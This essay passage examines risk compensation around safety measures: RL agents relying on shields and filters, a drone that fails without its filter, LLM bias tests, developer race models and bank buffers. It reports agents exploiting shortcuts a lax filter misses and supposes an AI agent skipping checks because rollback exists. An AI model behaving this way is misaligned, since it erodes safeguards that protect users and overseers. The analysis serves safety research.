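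So an agent can stop depending on its shield if it gets some practice without it. That practice still involves 27 violations on average, which developers could accept only where a violation does limited harm. Carr and colleagues recommend phasing out a shield when it is overcautious and the accidents it prevents are "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

Some dangers are too rare for an agent to learn about in this way. In the task where an agent must evade a faster robot, the shield blocked moves that had a very small chance of ending in a collision. Unshielded agents made those moves and usually avoided a collision, so they earned about as much reward as shielded agents. Drivers have the same difficulty learning about injuries they might suffer once in several hundred years.

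### A perfect filter that stays on

Both experiments are several years old and used small agents in simple games. Since then, researchers have mostly studied instead whether a permanent shield makes an agent worse at its task.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. Their proof concerns a perfect safety filter, which has two properties:

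- It replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.
- It leaves every safe action alone.

An action counts as safe only if the agent can still avoid failure from then on. If a car can no longer stop before it hits a wall, its driver has already acted unsafely.

In the proof, the filter turns whatever the agent proposes into something safe, so the agent can never act outside the set of safe behaviours. The filter also leaves safe proposals unchanged, so every behaviour in that set remains available. An agent that earns the most reward possible behind the filter therefore does as well as the best agent that never breaks the rule. Developers can build the filter first and then train the agent purely for performance, provided they keep the same filter on when the agent is in use.

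The last condition matters because the theorem can hold even when an agent depends completely on its filter. Suppose a robot is facing a wall and the filter turns "drive forward" into "stop". The robot earns the same reward whichever of the two it proposes, so both proposals are optimal, even though driving forward would cause a crash without the filter.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks. One filter checked each proposed action by simulating what would happen if the car then tried to come to a safe stop. With this filter, the car had no safety violations in five training runs on each task, and it earned at least as much reward as agents trained by two standard methods without a filter. This agrees with the theorem, but the filter stayed on during the experiment, so the results can't show how the car would have driven without it.

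A perfect filter is also hard to build. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods can't handle problems with more than about six continuous variables, and their car's observations had more than 40. They also tried a filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of which situations were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the two standard methods did.

A filter that is too strict blocks safe actions, which loses the agent reward. The strict shield in Snake kept the agent away from apples whenever there was a slight risk, which gave its opponent time to win. A filter that is too lax catches only some attempts at a forbidden shortcut. If the shortcut brings reward, the agent earns most from the attempts that the filter misses, and it will learn to repeat them unless it also loses points for breaking the rule.

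Pranger and Könighofer give a more recent comparison, with five training runs for each setting. In one task, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Agents with a shield fell in only a few times, while agents without one learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. So training without a shield doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to be safe, even if it worked better in Snake. The researchers didn't test their shielded agents with the shield removed.

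### A drone without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, did remove the filter. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, but set limits on its position that were 5% tighter than the figure, so the drone could follow the path exactly only by breaking them. During training, a filter corrected any unsafe command, and the drone lost more points for larger corrections. The researchers varied the weight of this penalty.

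The table shows how well the drones followed the path, on a scale where 250 is perfect.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a light penalty, the drone could barely fly the path without the filter, apparently because it had learned to give commands that worked only after the filter corrected them. With a penalty weight of 10, it flew as well without the filter as with it, though the results varied a lot between flights.

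Every drone broke the limits when it flew without the filter, even those trained with the heaviest penalties, although heavier penalties led to fewer violations. A penalty can apparently teach an agent to do its job without the filter but still leave it needing the filter to stay safe.

These penalties may have worked better than those in Snake because they grew with the size of the correction, so the drone could learn how far wrong it had been. In Snake, the penalty was 100 points for every blocked move, however dangerous the move was.

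Developers could create a dependent agent by accident. If they test only with the filter on, they will choose a weight of 1, which gives the highest score. A weight of 10 lowers the score by about 3 points out of 214, well within the variation between flights, and avoids a near-total collapse if the filter fails. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead advise never removing the filter. That is sound advice as long as it can be followed, but filters run on computers and sensors that can break.

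### Do language models compensate?

Unlike the snake and the drone, language models, the programs behind chatbots, can respond to being told about a safeguard. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases known from human psychology, including risk compensation.

Each test put the model in the role of a manager, such as one deciding whether to go ahead with a clinical trial. In the tests for risk compensation, the prompt described a risky option and its personal risk, and the model chose how likely it was to go ahead, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. A second version of the prompt added that the organisation had introduced a regulation that reduced the risk. The tests included 1,000 such pairs across 200 situations.

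The score for each pair is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one:

score = (answer with the new rule − answer without it) / larger answer

A model that moves from 50% to 70% scores 20/70, or about 0.29. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, also averaged about 0.29. Malberg and colleagues ranked the 30 biases by average score across all 20 models. Risk compensation came 22nd, with an average of 0.24 or below. A model that answered at random scored about zero.

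The models therefore seem to become somewhat more willing to take a risk when they read that it has fallen. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the score is relative. A rise of 10 percentage points scores 0.5 if it starts from 10%, but only 0.11 if it starts from 80%.

If the new rule removes a share e of the risk, the break-even rule implies that the manager cancels the whole benefit by going ahead 1/(1 − e) times as often, and the score is then exactly e. A score of 0.29 would therefore mean that the manager had cancelled the whole benefit of a rule that removes 29% of the risk. If the rule halves the risk, the same score corresponds to an offset of about 40%, so most of the benefit remains. These calculations apply to a single pair of answers, and an average over many pairs can hide large differences between them.

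### Is it a bias?

It may be sensible to take a risk more readily after it has fallen. Suppose a project gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 50 if it fails. With a 30% chance of failure, it loses 8 on average, so a good manager turns it down. If a new rule cuts that chance to 10%, the project gains 4 on average, so a good manager accepts it. A model that reasoned perfectly would go from never accepting the project to always accepting it and get the highest possible score for bias, while a model that ignored the new rule would score zero and make the wrong decision.

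Malberg and colleagues acknowledge that economists have explained risk compensation as rational behaviour, and Peltzman's drivers didn't misjudge anything. The test can show whether models respond to lower risk, but not whether they respond too much. To find that out, the researchers would have to state the gains, losses and probabilities, work out the best answer, and see whether models overshoot it.

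Another useful test would be to announce a rule that has nothing to do with the risk, just as the cycle helmets people wore had nothing to do with the gambling game they played. A manager who takes more risks with a clinical trial because the company has new fire doors is making a mistake under any theory.

All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how biased it was overall, so it isn't clear whether newer models would score higher or lower. The models also answered questions about imaginary managers. They didn't act on their answers and had nothing to lose if a trial failed.

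### The argument about cheap rollback

Risk compensation could matter more for language-model agents, which use a model to carry out tasks such as editing files or managing a database. Developers can protect against an agent's mistakes with rollback, which means saving a copy of everything before each change so they can restore it. But an agent may take less care if its mistakes are easy to undo.

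Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 actions. Checking them all takes 1,000 minutes and reduces its mistakes from 20 to 5. If each mistake takes 100 minutes to repair, checking is worthwhile because it avoids 1,500 minutes of repairs. Now suppose the developers add rollback, which repairs nine mistakes in ten, taking 10 minutes for each. The tenth can't be rolled back, perhaps because the agent has sent an email or made a payment, and still takes 100 minutes to repair. The average repair now takes 19 minutes, so checking avoids only 285 minutes of repairs, and an agent that minimizes total time will skip it.

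| | Mistakes | Mistakes that can't be undone | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rollback, agent checks | 5 | 5 | 500 minutes |
| Rollback, agent still checks | 5 | 0.5 | 95 minutes |
| Rollback, agent hurries | 20 | 2 | 380 minutes |

The offset is 70%. Rollback still helps, but it leaves four times as many irreversible mistakes as it would if the agent had kept checking.

This is only a theoretical argument, which applies Peltzman's reasoning to software. It assumes that the agent knows about the rollback and weighs repair time against its own working time. An agent whose training rewarded it only for finishing quickly might hurry with or without rollback. Rollback would then keep its full benefit, cutting repair time from 2,000 minutes to 380.

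Dependence could produce the same carelessness in a different way. If developers restore the files after every training episode, and deleting the wrong file never reduces the agent's reward, the agent has no chance to learn caution, just as the warehouse robot had none. It might then be just as careless when told that rollback is unavailable.

An agent that acts more boldly after reading about a backup shows risk compensation, but homeostasis and moral hazard are stronger analogies that each need further evidence. To show homeostasis, researchers would have to find that the agent's total losses return to their old level. An agent that keeps no record of earlier tasks would find it hard to restore that level across tasks. Moral hazard requires that the agent would have borne the loss itself without the safeguard. A language model doesn't bear the loss of a deleted database, with or without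 a backup, unless its training penalises it for the deletion.

### Does perceived risk steer an agent?

Peltzman and Wilde both assume that people act on the risk they perceive, but an AI agent may not. Carr and colleagues gave some unshielded agents a running list of the situations they might be in, which made it easier to tell when a move was dangerous. These agents learned faster but still made unsafe moves. Two of the Snake agents were penalized during training for every move the shield blocked, but they still crashed more often than the agent that had never had a shield.

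These agents estimated only how much reward each action would bring and had no concept of risk. A language model can describe a danger, but its actions might not match its description. It might call a command dangerous when asked, then run the same command halfway through a long task. Malberg and colleagues didn't ask models to estimate the risk, so their test can't show whether a lower estimate led to the bolder answers. The models might instead have taken the mention of a new rule as a hint to approve the plan.

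An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would give agents the same tasks with and without a working rollback, and tell half of each group that they have one. They would ask each agent how risky its next action is and count its irreversible mistakes. If agents that believe they have rollback report less risk and make more of these mistakes, whether or not the rollback exists, they are compensating. If they report less risk but act the same, perceived risk isn't affecting their actions. If mistakes depend only on whether an agent trained with rollback, the problem is dependence, and changing what the agent believes won't reduce the mistakes.

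## Developers and organisations that take more risk once protected

Even if an AI agent keeps its safety margin, the company that runs it can use up the added safety. Suppose a company fits its warehouse robots with a shield that halves collisions per trip. If it then runs twice as many robots, the total number of collisions returns to what it was, even though no robot behaves any worse. The company could also give the robots riskier jobs or stop paying someone to watch them.

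Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, applies reasoning like Peltzman's to an AI developer. In the model, added safety can make a catastrophe more likely even though the developer judges the danger correctly.

### A developer that chooses how far to go

The developer chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. Other people have already done an amount S of safety work. The system then either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or does no harm. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe, called survival, is

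e^(−C/S)

so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer gets nothing after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is the value of doing without the system. It therefore maximises

e^(−C/S)(C + k)

Increasing capability, C, raises C + k at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer stops where these rates are equal, at C = S − k, or releases nothing risky if S is below k. Survival at C = S − k is e^(k/S − 1).

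If k = 0, the developer thinks life without the system would be as bad as the catastrophe. When other people double S, the developer doubles C, so the probability of survival stays at 1/e, about 37%, and the offset is 100%.

Most people would much rather live without the system than die, which makes k positive. With k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and survival is 61%. If S rises to 4, the developer raises C to 3 and survival falls to 47%. Survival would have risen to 78% if the developer had kept C at 1, so the offset is 178%.

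Safety work can lead to more accidents if it makes an activity safe enough to be worth doing but still dangerous. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and fewer planes would crash in total.

The developer's own expected payoff also rises, from 1.2 to 1.9. But everyone else shares the risk of catastrophe and may get much less of the benefit.

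### What the result depends on

The important point is that safety work lets the developer have proportionally more capability at the same risk. The 37% figure has no special meaning, since with k = 0 and a survival chance of 1 − C²/S, survival would stay at two thirds.

The assumption that extra capability is always worth having is more doubtful. An airline gains little by flying more recklessly, so further safety work on aeroplanes mostly makes flying safer. The table shows the case where k = 1 and the developer has no use for capability above 3.

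| Safety work | Capability, no upper bound | Survival | Capability, at most 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

With the upper bound, safety work does harm at first and then helps. A legal cap on capability could avoid the harmful stage. If regulators held C at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would increase survival from 61% to 78%. As with an agent's buffer, the cap would have to cover everything that contributes to the harm. A cap on a system's size, for example, wouldn't stop the developer from giving it access to more computers.

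The developer can compensate less if the safety work protects a system it was going to release anyway but doesn't make a more powerful one safer. Like a driver, the developer also responds to how safe it thinks it is. If S rises from 2 to 4 but the developer believes it has risen to 6, it chooses C = 5 and the chance of survival falls to 29%. Even a developer that eventually compensates in full may take years to build the more capable system, and the risk is lower until then.

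The most serious objection is that a developer can compensate only if safety concerns are holding it back. In the bounded example, a developer that ignores the danger has already chosen C = 3, so doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 22% to 47% with no offset. A reader raised this objection with Trammell, who agreed that there wasn't much restraint in 2024 but expected more once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

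That seems right, and it means the size of the offset depends on the date and the developer. A company that delays a system for safety reasons has shown restraint that it could give up. The same reader noted that much safety research shows how dangerous systems are rather than making them safer. If tests reveal more danger than the developer expected, the model implies that the developer should choose less capability.

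### What competition adds

Competition gives developers another reason to use up added safety. In the *safety-performance tradeoff model*, created by Robert Trager and four colleagues, companies can build more capable systems if they accept a higher chance of disaster. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the model, asks what would happen if researchers found a cheap way to make many AI systems safer. A company that kept the extra safety might lose to a rival that used the discovery to build something more powerful, so competition can cancel the whole safety benefit.

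The benefit remains if companies are already at a "performance boundary", where further performance costs too much. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety. Modeling Cooperation adds that safety improvements raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, which it considers highly unlikely to hold in practice. But the model leaves out the possibility that safer methods encourage research that moves the boundary outwards.

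In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states racing to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use a cautious version, or use the most powerful version it can build. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, which the paper calls "enmity".

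In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, the cautious version has a 5% risk of disaster, and one state starts ahead. The table shows how the states behave in the safest equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither state wants to abandon). The last column shows the overall risk, calculated from the example's settings.

| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
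|---|---|---|
| 21% | Wait, then use the cautious version if the laggard catches up | About 4% |
| 16% | Use the most powerful version at once | About 17% |
| 6% | Use the most powerful version at once | About 6% |

A modest safety improvement quadruples the overall risk because both states then stop waiting. A much larger improvement removes most of the added risk, but the race is still more dangerous than when the powerful version was too risky to use. Safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the rivals are willing to use dangerous versions anyway.

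People in a race may respond less to the size of the risk than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but it raised the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

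Risk compensation predicts more unsafe choices when the maximum is 60% than when it is 90%, but the experiment found no significant difference. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so, and falling behind also tended to make them choose it. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need confirmation.

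The result fits the objection about restraint, since players who accept a 90% risk have little caution left to give up when the risk is 60%. But a setback harmed only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how developers would respond to a danger that threatens everyone.

Safety research could also raise total risk without making any developer bolder. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum post that uses P(doom) to mean the probability of catastrophe, argues that cautious companies adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. Suppose the cautious company's system has a 2% risk, the reckless company's has a 10% risk, and each is equally likely to win. The average risk is 6%. If safeguards halve the cautious company's risk but cut its chance of winning to one in five, the average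 rises to 8.2%.

This resembles selective recruitment among drivers more than risk compensation. It also depends on safeguards putting companies at a large disadvantage. The post concedes that safeguards may not slow companies down much, and that customers and investors may prefer safer companies.

### Leaving safety to somebody else

The developer in Trammell's model does no safety work of its own. A real developer might do less safety work when others do more, for example by cutting its testing because its customers will test the system. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a law can encourage this. In the paper's model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use.

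Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which the companies share equally, and adding x units of safety costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, giving the product a safety level of 2, and each earns 3. Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 1.8. The general developer can add no safety and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone.

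| Rule | Safety added by general developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Earnings of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 and 0.36 |
| General developer must reach 1.2, specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 and 3.36 |

The weak rule reduces safety because it guarantees a minimum level of safety that the general developer no longer has to help pay for. Rules for both companies prevent this, and in the example they leave both companies better off. In the full model, the companies also bargain over how to divide the revenue, but weak rules for the specialist alone can still reduce safety.

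### Failures that come later

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could do harm by postponing failure. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her grip the rock and climb higher, but she would then fall from a greater height, so it would be wrong to give her any. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

- AI will eventually fail badly, for example by killing at least 10,000 people.
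- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
- Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of its first failure.

If we should avoid whatever we expect to make things worse, then we shouldn't take these safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion few people would accept.

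The argument depends heavily on what happens after the first failure. Suppose the potential harm from a failure starts at 1 unit and doubles every year for ten years, and a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 10%.

| After a failure | Expected total harm at 50% a year | Expected total harm at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| People stop developing AI for good | 5 | 45 |
| Development continues as before | 512 | 102 |

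The safety measure makes the outcome nine times worse if an early failure would have ended development, but prevents four fifths of the harm if development would have continued anyway. Cappelen and colleagues give a similar counterexample themselves. If a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but we should obviously still save the village.

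They accept that the case for safety is stronger if a final catastrophe is coming regardless, but doubt that anyone can be sure it is. They add that seemingly safe AI may attract more funding, which would bring the catastrophe sooner. That would be close to the compensation in Trammell's model.

Optimists reject the first premise. If the risk of failure is 1% this year and halves every year, the chance that AI ever fails is about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures rely on fallible people and equipment, and that safety becomes harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while causing harm takes no precision. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will keep halving, but they don't make failure certain.

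Others would try to limit the damage, like someone putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think such measures face the same obstacles and may also delay failure. But they concede that some, such as handles fixed to the rock, could make a fall less harmful even if the climber gets higher.

The comparison with chalk also doesn't fit every safety measure. One reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected that the main measure some campaigners want is to pause or stop development, which would keep the climber near the ground. Another observed that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising safety methods. If so, withholding such methods won't stop them.

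### How organisations drift

These arguments treat a developer as a single decision-maker, but an organisation can lose its safety margin without anyone deciding to give it up. Rasmussen (1997) argues in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that managers push for efficiency while staff look for ways to save effort, and that both pressures move everyday practice towards the boundary of safe operation. Campaigns for a safety culture work against both pressures.

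Rasmussen gives the example of a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People in different parts of the shipping business made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and crew working patterns. Each was trying to save money or time, and none could easily see how much the others' decisions had already weakened the ship's defences.

An AI developer with several layers of safeguards could have the same problem. Suppose three teams each run a check that catches 90% of dangerous faults, so one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. If one team switches to a faster check that catches only 70%, three in 1,000 get through, which may seem acceptable. If all three teams switch because they trust the others, 27 in 1,000 get through.

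Organisations can drift without any added protection, because the pressure to save money and effort is constant. An organisation that moves closer to the boundary after installing a safeguard might have done so anyway. Rasmussen says that people often adapted to local safety improvements in ways that cancelled them, which is closer to risk compensation, but he doesn't estimate how much of the benefit was lost. Accident investigations also give a biased sample, because they leave out organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves.

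### Banks and their capital buffers

Banks provide better measurements of how organisations treat a buffer. Regulators require a bank to hold a minimum amount of capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses. They also set a buffer above this minimum that the bank may use to keep lending in bad times. A bank that uses its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses, and may look weak to investors.

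The pandemic tested whether banks would use their capital buffers. *Bank capital buffers and lending in the euro area during the pandemic* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2021) compared banks whose capital was less than 3 percentage points above the top of the buffer with banks that had more room. The banks closer to the buffer reduced lending to companies by 2.7 percentage points relative to the others and shifted towards safer assets. Companies that relied on these banks borrowed 5.3% less than companies that borrowed mostly from banks with more room.

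These banks apparently treated the top of the buffer as a new minimum. They may simply have been weaker banks, but the researchers also checked their results by matching these banks with similar ones. Mathur, Naylor and Rajan (2023) found that British banks with less room above their buffers also protected their capital, by charging more for loans and tightening terms on riskier lending. IFR's *Capital buffers face tweak amid stigma stress* describes a similar finding for American banks, which cut credit to small private firms.

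Couaillier and colleagues estimate that when regulators lowered banks' capital requirements, the relief increased lending by 3.1%. But allowing banks to fall below a further recommended level of capital had no significant effect on lending.

Regulators wanted banks to use their buffers in the crisis and saw the banks' reluctance as a problem, but it is encouraging for anyone who wants a buffer to stay intact. The banks stayed above a threshold set well over the real minimum because falling below it would have had bad consequences for them. An AI developer that sets its own safety margin may face no such consequences, and can lower the margin whenever it likes.

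A buffer need not be expensive in ordinary times either. In *Buying insurance at low economic cost*, Behn, Forletta and Reghezza found that increases in buffer requirements since the pandemic had no significant effect on the average bank's lending to companies. But none of these findings shows whether a bank with a larger buffer takes more risk in ways that capital rules don't measure.

### Safeguards as grounds for release

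Direct evidence about AI developers would have to come from their decisions to release systems. Trammell suggests that training AI systems on human feedback, which makes them more reliable, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. A company might say in its release document that a new safeguard made a system safe enough to release. Such a statement would show that the safeguard affected the decision, but not that it increased the risk.

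Suppose a new system would cause ten serious incidents a year without a filter and one with the filter. The effect of releasing the filtered system depends on what the company would have done otherwise.

| Without the filter, the company would have | Incidents without the filter | Incidents after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Released the new system anyway | 10 | 1 |
| Kept offering an older system | 2 | 1 |
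| Offered nothing | 0 | 1 |

If the company is telling the truth about its reasons, we can rule out the first row, but we can't tell which of the other two applies. In the second row, the release makes people safer even though the company has compensated. If the filter would have cut the older system's incidents from 2 to 0.2, moving to the new system gives up 0.8 of the expected reduction of 1.8, an offset of 44%. In the third row, incidents rise, but the offset is undefined because there was no harm for the filter to reduce.

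The company could also cite the filter in the release document to justify a decision it had already made for commercial reasons. To measure an offset, researchers would need to know the company's release plans from before the filter was ready, and how much harm each option would have caused. A company could make this possible by recording in advance which systems it would release with and without a planned safeguard.
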